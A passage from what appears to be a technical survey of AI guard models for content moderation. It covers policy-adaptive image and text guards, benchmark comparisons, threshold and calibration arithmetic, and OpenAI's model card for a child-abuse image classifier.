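The existing guards did worse than chance on the shift score because they nearly always gave the same picture the same verdict, even when the policy changed. They included SafeGuard-VL, which the SafeEditBench developers had trained to follow policies. Larger general-purpose models did better than smaller ones, but the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL still averaged only 27.4, barely better than chance.

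PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the best shift scores by a wide margin. But on the held-out policies, which differ from those in its training data, Gemini 3 Flash was right more often (78.3% compared with 69.9%), with no training for this task. Both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 now have stronger successors. Gemini 3 Flash took about six seconds per picture and PolicyShiftGuard took 0.16, so an operator with heavy traffic might still prefer the small guard.

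PolicyShiftGuard's held-out shift score is higher than its accuracy, even though a pair needs two correct verdicts. This is possible because the two measures weight cases differently. Three of the seven categories have only one held-out policy, so switching policies within the held-out half cannot reverse a verdict in those categories. They contain nearly 30% of the held-out cases but probably contribute little to the shift score.

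One of those three policies is for a bank's identity checks, and it blocks every picture except identity documents and bank cards. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right in only 4.7% of the privacy cases in the held-out half. It almost always passed harmless-looking pictures, such as landscapes, that the policy blocks. Operators who need such an allow-list would do better to ask the guard whether the picture shows an identity document and have ordinary software reverse the answer.

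### Training on pairs of policies

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-VL. The first is supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, each with a picture, a full set of rules and an answer, which is "false" if nothing breaks the rules or "true" with the number of a violated category. The researchers shuffled the order of the policies and changed their labels so the model could not learn, for example, that the third policy is usually the one violated. For the 7B model, shuffling raised average F1 from 65.7 to 72.9. But it lowered the shift score on held-out policies by almost ten points, so shuffling alone did not teach the model to change its verdict when the policy changed.

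The second stage uses 1,908 pairs. Both halves of a pair have the same picture, but one policy blocks it and the other allows it. To make the pairs, the researchers wrote 14 extra policies that do not appear in the test, including one for a dating app and one for a museum archive. Training adds this penalty for each pair:

penalty = max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

Here s_block is the model's score for "unsafe" under the policy that blocks the picture, s_allow is its score under the policy that allows it, and m is the target gap between them. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the gap is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.6. The penalty falls to zero once the gap reaches 1. A model that gives the picture the same score under both policies gets a penalty of m, however confident it is.

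Training on the pairs helped only with this penalty. After the first stage, the 7B model's average F1 was 72.9. Training on the pairs without the penalty reduced it to 59.2, and training with it raised it to 76.9. The gain came from unfamiliar policies. The shift score rose from 57.5 to 70.4 on the held-out half but fell from 83.1 to 73.8 on the familiar half. An operator whose policy never changes would therefore be better off stopping after the first stage.

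PolicyShiftGuard-7B also scored 61.7 on SafeEditBench, 12 points above the best guard from that test's developers. This is good evidence that it learned something general, since other people chose the pictures and policies. However, according to its published description, it may fail on policies, languages and kinds of pictures outside its own benchmark. The policies in that benchmark are nearly all short, structured and in English, so a long policy in German would be a much harder test.

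### Relabelling an item under edited rules

*SingGuard* applies a similar idea to text as well as images. It edits a rule, relabels the same item under the edited rule, and trains the model on it. Some edits make an unsafe item safe by narrowing the rule, adding an exemption, or requiring evidence of intent. Others widen the rule so that a safe item becomes unsafe. Some training examples include the whole policy and others only one rule, with varied wording and order. A language model also generates rules outside the taxonomy, such as a ban on certain behaviour in sports, and other models check them.

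The test has 2,000 cases, divided equally among the four possible changes. The table compares SingGuard in slow mode with Qwen3-VL-8B, an untuned general-purpose model:

| Usual verdict → correct verdict under the new rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
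| Average | 64.7% | 74.2% |

In the first row, the rule that usually covers the item is missing and a new rule covers it instead. The average rose from about 0.65 to 0.74 with training. All the improvement is in the two rows where the correct verdict is "unsafe", so training made SingGuard better at enforcing a new ban. In the other two rows, where the new policy allows the item, it was slightly worse than the untuned model.

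Even so, SingGuard missed 43% of the items that only a new rule prohibited, so an operator who adds a ban could find that much of the newly banned content still gets through. The miss rate might be higher for rules with exceptions. The training data contain exemptions, but the test adds and removes whole rules, so it doesn't show whether SingGuard would correctly apply the museum clause in the German policy.

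### Telling neighbouring rules apart

Shieldstral's training paired the same unsafe text with questions about neighbouring rules. To test whether the guard could also tell unfamiliar rules apart, Mistral's developers kept the question the same and changed the text. One question is whether a text describes deliberate physical harm. The guard should answer "yes" for a text about an assault and "no" for one about a kidnapping, although both are unsafe. The test has 90 such questions and uses the separate taxonomy that Mistral wrote for evaluation. Different language models wrote and checked the test texts, so that Shieldstral would be less likely to recognise the style of its training data.

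*Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 91.3% on this test for its guard, which answers with one word. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is nearly seven times as large and writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 94.1%. A small guard can therefore come close to a much larger one when the rules are short and clear.

The result is weaker evidence about real policies, because each rule in the test is a single question without exceptions and Mistral designed the test to measure the skill it had trained. The test contains only text, so the result is no evidence about images. High scores are also easier to get than they look. In a validation set built the same way, the base model never answered "yes" and was right 37.8% of the time, so "yes" was correct for the other 62.2%. Answering "yes" to everything would have given an F1 of 77%.

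### Describing the harm before judging it

SafeGuard-VL's developers suspected that general-purpose models misjudge unsafe pictures partly because they describe them poorly. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL to caption such pictures, it tended to leave out the explicit details. If a model describes a picture of a stabbing as two people in a kitchen, for example, the description contains little to check against a rule on violence.

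Training therefore began with captions instead of verdicts. Qwen2.5-VL captioned about 100,000 unsafe pictures from the internet, and Gemma 27B, a more permissive model, added the details Qwen had left out. Fine-tuning on these captions taught the model to describe harm without teaching it any policy. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the model was shown a picture with a policy and rewarded for giving the correct verdict under that policy.

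According to the paper, Gemma had to add unsafe details to the caption and leave the rest unchanged. The published prompt, however, includes an instruction to "delete or ignore" anything unrelated to the harm. Anyone reproducing the method should decide which instruction to use, because a caption that mentions a revolver but omits the museum case around it leaves out the fact an exception depends on.

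On UnsafeBench, a public test of unsafe images, F1 rose at each step:

| Training | F1 on UnsafeBench | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 56.9 |
| Captions without the added details | 53.2 | 54.5 |
| Captions with the added details | 67.0 | 53.4 |
| Captions with the added details, then reinforcement learning | 72.2 | 53.1 |

The added details account for 14 points, so learning to describe harm clearly helps a model recognise it. But the developers ran UnsafeBench with only one policy, and they published SafeEditBench scores only for versions trained with reinforcement learning alone, not for the version trained on captions. Learning to describe harm may also help a guard adapt to new rules, but nobody has shown this yet.

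### Reasoning about an unfamiliar policy

Singh and colleagues tested Nemotron 3.5 with and without written reasoning on DynaGuardrail and CoSA, two sets of text cases that come with their own policies. DynaGuardrail groups its policies by subject, and CoSA gives each scenario its own rules, such as those for a game developer or a film company.

| Test | Policy | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning |
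|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuardrail | General safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| DynaGuardrail | Finance | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| DynaGuardrail | Tax | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DynaGuardrail | Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CoSA | Game | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| CoSA | Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CoSA | Arab book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| CoSA | Language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CoSA | Film | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Reasoning left the overall average unchanged, but it raised F1 in five rows and lowered it in three. It raised F1 by 11 points for the game policy and lowered it by 13 for the film policy. The policies' subjects don't explain these differences, so an operator has to test its own policy with and without reasoning. Some of the variation may be chance, especially if a scenario has few cases. This guard and another, Granite Guardian 3.3, both got perfect scores for language learning, which suggests that this scenario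 is too easy to tell guards apart.

These are good scores for text, and Nemotron 3.5 had the advantage of being trained on policies from finance, health care and education. Neither set of results shows whether it would judge the same item differently under a different policy.

On PolicyShiftBench, reasoning helped a large untuned model and hurt the small trained ones. The average shift score of Qwen3.5-35B, a general-purpose model, rose from 18.6 to 29.8 when it reasoned first, but the time per picture increased from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. Training PolicyShiftGuard-7B to write its reasoning lowered its average F1 from 72.9 to 64.0 in the first stage. In the second stage, the reasoning version scored 64.6 and the direct version 76.9. The second-stage comparison is not entirely fair because the reasoning version was trained with reinforcement learning instead of the paired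 penalty.

### How far a policy can replace retraining

A written policy can save an operator from retraining a guard for every new rule, but only if the guard's developers trained it to follow changing policies or it is a strong general-purpose model. Giving a written policy to most older image guards doesn't help. Under PolicyShiftBench's held-out policies, even the better models got between two and three verdicts in ten wrong, while people got one in ten wrong. That is accurate enough to choose which pictures a reviewer sees first, but not to remove pictures automatically under a new law.

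The evidence is more encouraging for text. Short rules work well when each can be expressed as a single question, and splitting a complicated policy into such questions is probably the easiest improvement to make. Changing only the policy also seems safer for relaxing a rule than for adding one, since both models in SingGuard's test handled lifted bans much better than new ones.

As the Southeast Asian tests suggested, a policy cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. A policy can ban insults to a royal family, but it cannot list every nickname and visual joke that local people would recognise. For such content, the operator still needs to collect local examples and train the guard further.

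An operator can find out which problem its guard has by testing it on about a hundred borderline pictures. People label each picture under both the old policy and the new one, and the operator counts how many the guard judges correctly under both. For each failure, the operator then asks the guard a plain factual question, such as "Does this picture show a Nazi swastika?" If the answer is correct, the guard recognised the symbol but misapplied the rule, so the operator should simplify the policy or try another guard. If the answer is wrong, rewriting the policy will not help.

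## Measuring accuracy and setting the threshold

Before deciding what should happen to flagged uploads, an operator needs to know how many ordinary uploads the guard model would wrongly flag. Testing the model on a hundred borderline pictures can show whether it applies a policy correctly, but not how often it makes this mistake, because ordinary uploads are mostly holiday photos and screenshots. The F1 scores that developers publish do not provide this number either.

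### The same guard on a test set and on live traffic

Suppose a guard catches 90% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. A developer tests it on 2,000 images, half of them unsafe. An operator then runs it on a million uploads, of which 1% are unsafe.

| | Test set of 2,000 | A million uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images caught | 900 | 9,000 |
| Unsafe images missed | 100 | 1,000 |
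| Safe images wrongly flagged | 30 | 29,700 |
| Precision | 97% | 23% |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

Recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both columns. Precision collapses because the live traffic has 99 safe images for every unsafe one, and 3% of a very large number is still large. In general,

precision = (u × recall) ÷ (u × recall + (1 − u) × false-positive rate)

where u is the share of items that are unsafe. If only one upload in a thousand is unsafe, the same guard catches 900 unsafe images in a million, wrongly flags 29,970 safe ones, and has a precision of 3%.

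If 1% of uploads are unsafe, perfect recall would raise precision only from 23% to 25%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 38%. For half the flags to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.9%.

An operator should therefore ask the developer for recall and the false-positive rate at a stated threshold, estimate how much of its own traffic is unsafe, and do this calculation itself. But the false-positive rate depends on which safe images were in the test. The measured rate will be higher than the rate on ordinary uploads if the test included many medical photographs and museum exhibits, and lower if it included many landscapes.

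### What a score of 0.82 means

A score of 0.82 from a guard such as Shieldstral means an 82% chance that the item is unsafe only if the guard is calibrated. In a calibrated guard, about 82% of the items that score 0.82 are unsafe, as are about 30% of those that score 0.3. To check calibration, a developer groups labelled items into bands by score and counts the unsafe items in each band. If only 60% of the items that score near 0.8 are unsafe, software can convert later scores of 0.8 to 0.6. The conversion makes scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't change the order of the items, so the guard gets no better at separating safe items from unsafe ones.

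A guard that is calibrated on a test set can be badly wrong on live traffic, for the same reason that precision collapses. A score of 0.82 corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1 that the item is unsafe. If the developer calibrated the guard on a set that was half unsafe, and 1% of live traffic is unsafe, the odds become

4.5 × (1 ÷ 99) = 0.045

which is a probability of about 4%. An item would have to score 0.99 before it was as likely to be unsafe as safe. This correction assumes that the safe and unsafe items in live traffic resemble those in the test set, which they often don't. Labelling a sample of live traffic and calibrating on that is more reliable.

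*Shieldstral* uses "calibrated" more loosely, to refer to the strictness set by the instruction. Changing that instruction presumably shifts the scores, so an operator who rewrites it has to check the scores' calibration again.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A threshold settles how many false alarms an operator will accept to avoid one miss. Let p be the probability that an item is unsafe, M the cost of a miss, and A the cost of a false alarm. Passing the item has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. Flagging is cheaper when

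p > A ÷ (A + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad, it should be 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09. Shieldstral's default of 0.5 is therefore the best choice only if the scores are calibrated for the operator's traffic and the two mistakes are equally bad. Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 is no better, because F1 doesn't depend on how bad each mistake is.

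Only the harm of a miss relative to that of a false alarm matters, so nobody has to measure either in absolute terms. This ratio differs by category. Missing a terrorist recruitment video is much worse than missing a swear word, so each category needs its own threshold.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT will interrupt attempts to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with a warning, remove the conversation and pause access for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. A mistaken warning is unpleasant but brief, so an operator can set a much lower threshold for warnings than for reports.

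Reports take up prosecutors' time even when the classifier is right about the picture. *One Law, Two Problems* (Wilde, 2026) describes about 2,300 cases from 2024 in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, in which criminals hijacked social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. Automated systems flagged the posts, and those flags would count as correct in any measure of precision, although the people accused had done nothing wrong. A prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it, in a unit where 13 prosecutors each complete more than a thousand investigations a year.

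### A worked example

This table groups the million uploads from the earlier example by the guard's score. The numbers are invented, but they match the guard's 90% recall and 3% false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5.

| Score | Unsafe images | Safe images | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 6,000 | 1,000 | 86% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 29% |
| 0.80–0.95 | 600 | 7,700 | 7% |
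| 0.50–0.80 | 400 | 16,000 | 2.4% |
| 0.20–0.50 | 300 | 59,300 | 0.5% |
| Below 0.20 | 700 | 901,000 | 0.08% |

Suppose the operator automatically removes every flagged image, and thinks that leaving one unsafe image up is as bad as wrongly removing ten safe ones. An image is then worth removing if its chance of being unsafe is above 9%. Only the top two bands qualify, so the threshold should be 0.95. The total costs confirm this, counting a wrong removal as 1 and a miss as 10:

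| Threshold | Wrongly removed | Missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 41,000 |
| 0.95 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.80 | 13,700 | 1,400 | 27,700 |
| 0.50 | 29,700 | 1,000 | 39,700 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 lets through 1,000 more unsafe images but avoids wrongly removing 23,700 safe ones. For this guard and this traffic, 0.5 is the best available threshold only if missing an unsafe image is between about 40 and 200 times as bad as removing a safe one.

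The operator can do better by sending uncertain images to people. If a review costs R and reviewers are always right, review is the cheapest option when

R ÷ M < p < 1 − R ÷ A

If a review costs a fifth as much as a wrong removal, the operator should review images with a 2% to 80% chance of being unsafe, which are those scoring from 0.50 to 0.99. The guard removes images above that range and passes those below it. The total cost falls to 17,340, made up of 1,000 for wrong removals, 6,340 for reviews and 10,000 for misses. This total assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they passed one in ten of the unsafe images they saw, it would rise by only 3,000.

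This plan sends 31,700 images to reviewers, who would need about 264 hours at 30 seconds per image. More than half of the images score between 0.50 and 0.80, and only 400 of those 16,400 are unsafe. Letting that group through without review would roughly halve the work and raise the total cost by only 720, so a small team should remove it from the queue first.

Reviewers should also start with the highest scores. Google's Content Safety API, a classifier listed in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, helps by assigning each image or video a priority for review. The calculation doesn't include any harm an image does while it waits in the queue, so an operator may want to hide the highest-scoring images until someone has checked them.

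### Counting what the guard missed

An operator can measure precision on live traffic by having people check a random sample of flagged images. Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed images are scattered among the hundreds of thousands that the guard passed.

In the example, 700 unsafe images and 901,000 safe ones score below 0.20. A random sample of 1,000 images from that band would contain no unsafe images almost half the time. Finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, because at a higher rate, a sample this size would contain no unsafe images less than 5% of the time. In this band, 0.3% is 2,700 images. The operator could not tell from the sample whether the guard's recall was 90% or 75%.

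Sampling each score band separately is still better than sampling all traffic, because more of the labelling effort goes where unsafe images are common. User complaints and a second guard's flags can reveal more misses, though users won't report what they don't find offensive, and the second guard may miss the same images. An operator that reviews only flagged items learns nothing about misses. OpenAI's human experts, for example, review possible child sexual abuse only after a classifier flags it, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). Privacy is a good reason for that limit, but it means the operator has to measure recall on a labelled test set.

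### What a regional test set needs

A test set for one country or region needs more than translated examples.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Items that people in the region made or posted | Adapted foreign examples contain only the harms on the foreign list |
| Safe items that resemble local violations | Without them, a guard that flags every royal portrait or religious symbol can score well |
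| Several local raters for each item | One label cannot show whether an item is disputed |
| Separate results for each language and category | An average can hide a complete failure in one of them |
| Margins of error | Small sets produce large differences by chance |
| A random sample of ordinary local traffic | The false-positive rate on look-alikes is not the rate on normal uploads |
| No items, or near copies of them, from the training data | The guard may have memorised the answers |

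Testers can make look-alikes with a method that OpenAI used to reduce bias in its 2024 moderation model. OpenAI wrote sentence templates such as "... is selfish" and filled the gap with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. Adding 69,000 of these examples to the training data of an earlier version raised its average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. A regional tester could write similar pairs using local groups, nicknames and insults. For pictures, the tester might combine one photograph with two captions.

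Testers should report results for the look-alikes and the random sample separately, and use the false-positive rate from only the random sample to calculate live precision. They should also report separate results for items on which local raters disagreed, because an error on one of these is less serious than missing a death threat.

Overall recall can hide poor performance in one category. Suppose 80% of the unsafe items in a test are pornography and 20% are local insults. A guard that catches 97.5% of the pornography and 60% of the insults has an overall recall of 90%, the same as the guard in the earlier example. An operator who saw only the overall figure would not know that the guard misses four in ten local insults.

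For a recall or false-positive rate of p measured on n items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a recall of 90%, the margin of error is 6 percentage points for 100 unsafe items and 3 points for 400, so halving the margin takes four times as many items. A test with ten categories in four languages needs 4,000 unsafe items to have 100 in every combination. A developer who can't collect that many should collect enough for the most serious categories first, and publish the item counts for the rest so that readers can see how uncertain those results are.

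The formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%, so testers should use a method such as the Wilson interval there, which statistics software usually includes. For example, TWGuard, the Taiwanese text guard, caught 125 of 133 unsafe prompts, which gives a recall of 94% and a range of about 89% to 97%. The range for Llama Guard 3 on the same prompts is 48% to 65%, so chance does not explain TWGuard's lead on that test. TWGuard wrongly flagged only one of 532 safe prompts, but the range for its false-positive rate is 0.03% to 1.1%, which means anywhere from about 300 to about 11,000 false alarms per million safe messages.

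### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

Accuracy is especially hard to measure for child sexual abuse images. They are rare in most traffic, the test material is illegal to possess, and missed images and false alarms are both serious. OpenAI notes in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* that a company in the United States may not test an AI model with such images, even simulated ones.

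On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects these images. A model card briefly describes a model's intended use, performance and limits. OpenAI's was the first published for this kind of classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that receives reports of such material, made the measurements possible by giving OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing.

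The model card separates offline evaluation, which runs the classifier on a fixed set of labelled images held back from training, from online evaluation, which uses images from live traffic. ROOST says the card explains why precision can differ greatly between the two. The rarity of abusive images alone can produce such a difference. If one upload in 10,000 were abusive, a classifier with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch 90 abusive images in a million uploads and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, for a precision of about 8%.

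For the online evaluation, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America reports an estimate that switching to the new classifier would cut the number of flagged images by 48% and still catch about as many abusive ones. It also reports that the new classifier's flags were about twice as likely to be right. The second result follows from the first, because a tool that finds the same number of abusive images with 52 flags instead of 100 has 1.9 times the precision. Reviewers would have far fewer innocent images to look at.

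Doubled precision could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, and the two cases would require very different numbers of reviewers. The comparison also measures recall only relative to the old tool, so it does not count images that both tools missed.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and their results measure different things:

| Partner | Result | What it measures |
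|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse images | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to action |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall for one kind of material |

The threefold difference between the results for fal and invideo AI can't be attributed to the classifier's accuracy alone, because a ban also depends on the company's rules and on evidence about the account, and fal counted only high-confidence flags. SafetyKit's 90% is the most encouraging result for recall, but it doesn't measure false alarms.

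The card also reports results by estimated age, race and sex. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss images tagged Black. An overall figure could have hidden this gap. If a tenth of the test images had been tagged Black and the classifier had caught 87% of the rest, its overall recall would have been 84%.

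Adjusting the threshold is an awkward remedy. To apply a lower threshold only to images of Black children, software would first have to guess each child's race, and it would sometimes guess wrong. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of the missed images, but it would also lengthen the review queue. It would not remove the cause, which OpenAI would have to look for in the training data and the model.

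According to ROOST, the card also says that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. A video platform could run it on individual frames, but would have to measure the results itself.

### What outside experts welcomed and what they wanted

Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed the card mainly because it gives safety teams what they need to set thresholds and plan human review. They praised its detail on the trade-off between precision and recall and credited OpenAI with making the racial gap visible. Their praise is not entirely independent, because Camille François, who co-wrote the article, is the founding president of ROOST. ROOST's free moderation tool, Coop, supported the classifier from its first day. Still, they did not play down the gap, and said OpenAI should investigate its causes and demonstrate improvement.

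Their most specific criticism is that the racial categories come from the United States and do not measure physical appearance. An operator in India, for example, would learn little from a result for images tagged "Asian", which could cover children from Mumbai, Manila and Tokyo. Seven months earlier, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, had asked developers for error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region.

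OpenAI could not fill the other gap alone. The developers of competing classifiers have not published comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether 61.3% is unusually bad. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images. Some developers train on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which avoids handling illegal material but misses abuse that doesn't trigger both. Customers usually can't find out which method a product uses. François and colleagues say that safety teams without such information set thresholds incorrectly, misallocate their reviewers, and sometimes abandon the tools.

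One objection to publishing error rates is that offenders could learn where a classifier is weak. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that a platform should not depend on any single tool. The reply is persuasive for broad figures such as recall by age group, which help a safety team decide what to review but don't give an offender a way to evade the classifier. It would be weaker for exact thresholds or examples of missed images, which a developer can share privately with approved customers.

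François and colleagues propose closed evaluation servers to make classifiers comparable. A trusted body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation would hold a test set of verified images, developers would submit their models, and the server would return results by type of content and demographic group. Developers would not have to possess the images, and none would have to publish results before there were others to compare them with. OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests in its card, and ROOST has begun researching the accuracy of these tools. A server run by an American or British organisation would probably hold mostly the kinds of images reported to it, so measuring accuracy for children in other regions would require test sets built from local cases.

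## Comparing guards with general-purpose filters

No one yet runs a shared test server for guard models, so buyers have to compare them mostly from tables that developers publish about their own products. Those tables cover fixed-policy guards such as Llama Guard 4 and the text guard Qwen3Guard, adaptive guards such as Nemotron 3.5, SingGuard and Shieldstral, and single-category detectors such as NudeNet. Some also include large general models that developers simply asked to judge each item, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

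The ranking depends heavily on whether the input is an image, a text or both.

### Images with text

Singh and colleagues report these F1 scores on two tests that pair pictures with requests:

| Model | VLGuard | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3-4B, untuned | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Gemma has a third as many parameters as Llama Guard 4 and was not trained as a guard, yet it did better on VLGuard and about as well on MM-SafetyBench. An older guard is therefore not necessarily better than a small general-purpose model. NVIDIA's set-up probably did not cause the low Llama Guard scores, because *SingGuard* reports almost the same figures on VLGuard, 0.65 and 0.34.

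The MM-SafetyBench column is harder to interpret. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, list every item in that test as unsafe. Without safe items there can be no false alarms, so precision is always 100% and

F1 = 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall)

A program that flagged everything would score a perfect 1. If NVIDIA used the test in this form, Nemotron's 0.71 means it caught 55% of the items, and Llama Guard 4's 0.61 means it caught 44%. Google's ShieldGemma 2, which wasn't designed for conversations that mix text and images, scored 0.97 on MM-SafetyBench in Ant Group's tests. It scored only 0.70 on VLGuard, where more than half the items are safe, so it may flag too much.

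Ant Group averaged F1 scores over eight sets of results for images with text. Among the guards, SingGuard-8B scored 0.91, LLaVAShield scored 0.88 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.50. Among the general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 scored 0.83 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.77. Size matters a lot for general-purpose models used as filters. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 0.82 with 235 billion parameters and 0.65 with eight billion.

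### Images alone

*SingGuard* also tests models on pictures without any text. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | UnsafeBench | Adult images | Hateful memes | Weapons | Crime scenes | Violence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-4B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
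| LlavaGuard | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

An F1 of 0.0025 almost certainly means Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged hardly any of the weapons. The model can process pictures, as its score of 0.83 on adult images shows. But Meta built it to classify conversations, and a photograph of a rifle with no question attached isn't a request for help with a crime. *Shieldstral* gives a similar explanation for the weaker results of Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron 3.5 on image-only tests. An operator who needs to screen uploaded photographs should be wary of any guard built for chat, even if it scores well on VLGuard.

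Some of these tests are fairly easy. Ant Group took part of the weapon, crime and violence material from ordinary object-recognition collections, so a guard can do well by recognising objects. LLaVAShield and all three sizes of SingGuard scored 1.00 on violence, so the violence test can no longer distinguish between good guards.

Memes are harder, and the general models did best on them, with GPT-5.1 scoring 0.88 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.87. Judging a meme requires reading the caption and knowing something about the people it targets, which probably favours a large model with more general knowledge.

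UnsafeBench alone lowers GPT-5.1's average from 0.87 to 0.81. Ant Group counted any answer without a readable verdict as an error, so refusals to classify explicit pictures may explain part of the low score. UnsafeBench also covers spam and deception, which a general model may not classify as safety problems.

### Detectors for sexual images

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* breaks down UnsafeBench results by category. The table gives F1 as a percentage, and a dash means no score. SD_Filter is the safety filter made for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and MultiHeaded is an older classifier that covers five categories.

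| Tool | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Hate | Political | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 62.4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | 73.8 | – | – | – | – | – |
| SD_Filter | 78.5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | 75.7 | 42.6 | – | 29.2 | 60.0 | – |
| Llama Guard | 44.6 | 13.2 | 23.5 | 0 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 51.2 | 50.0 | 59.6 | 26.3 | 12.2 | 43.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 72.9 | 57.5 | 15.0 | 24.1 | 61.3 | 47.3 |
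| SafeGuard-VL | 89.0 | 70.5 | 55.2 | 50.6 | 74.9 | 72.2 |

On sexual images, the Stable Diffusion filter beat three broader guards, and even NudeNet, the weakest of the detectors, beat two of them. For a site whose only rule is "no nudity", replacing a working detector with Llama Guard or QwenGuard would have been a mistake. But the detectors don't detect self-harm or hate, so a site with broader rules needs another tool too.

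SafeGuard-VL scored 89.0, more than ten points above the best detector, which suggests that a broad guard no longer has to be worse at this task. However, SafeGuard-VL's own developers made the comparison, and they copied some of the other scores from earlier work instead of running every tool under the same conditions.

The detectors could still be useful alongside a newer guard. An operator could run both a detector and the guard on every upload and send any picture they classify differently to a reviewer. The published scores don't show how often the two would differ.

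### Text alone

Guards specialized for text still do better on text-only inputs. Singh and colleagues averaged F1 over three English tests, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.89 on prompts and 0.86 on replies, compared with 0.85 and 0.83 for Nemotron 3.5. Nemotron's ability to process images would not make up for that gap in a text-only chatbot.

The gap on prompts is one point on Aegis 2.0, which NVIDIA made, but five points on WildGuard and XSTest, which other groups made. XSTest is designed to identify guards that flag prompts merely for containing alarming words. It includes 250 safe prompts that use words common in dangerous requests, and 200 unsafe prompts.

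General models do about as well as guard models on text prompts. In *SingGuard*, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.86 on prompts, compared with 0.87 for SingGuard-8B and 0.85 for Qwen3Guard in its strict mode. On replies, GPT-5.1 fell to 0.78, while SingGuard-4B scored 0.88. The largest Qwen3-VL, also a general model, scored 0.85 on replies, so not all general models share this weakness.

The same comparison tests Qwen3Guard in a strict mode, which counts the model's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. Switching from loose to strict mode raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.80 on SorryBench, a test of requests that an assistant should arguably refuse, but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.68 on OpenAI's moderation test. Changing how this one label is counted therefore moved the model's score by more than most of the differences between competing guards.

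### Testing on one's own benchmark

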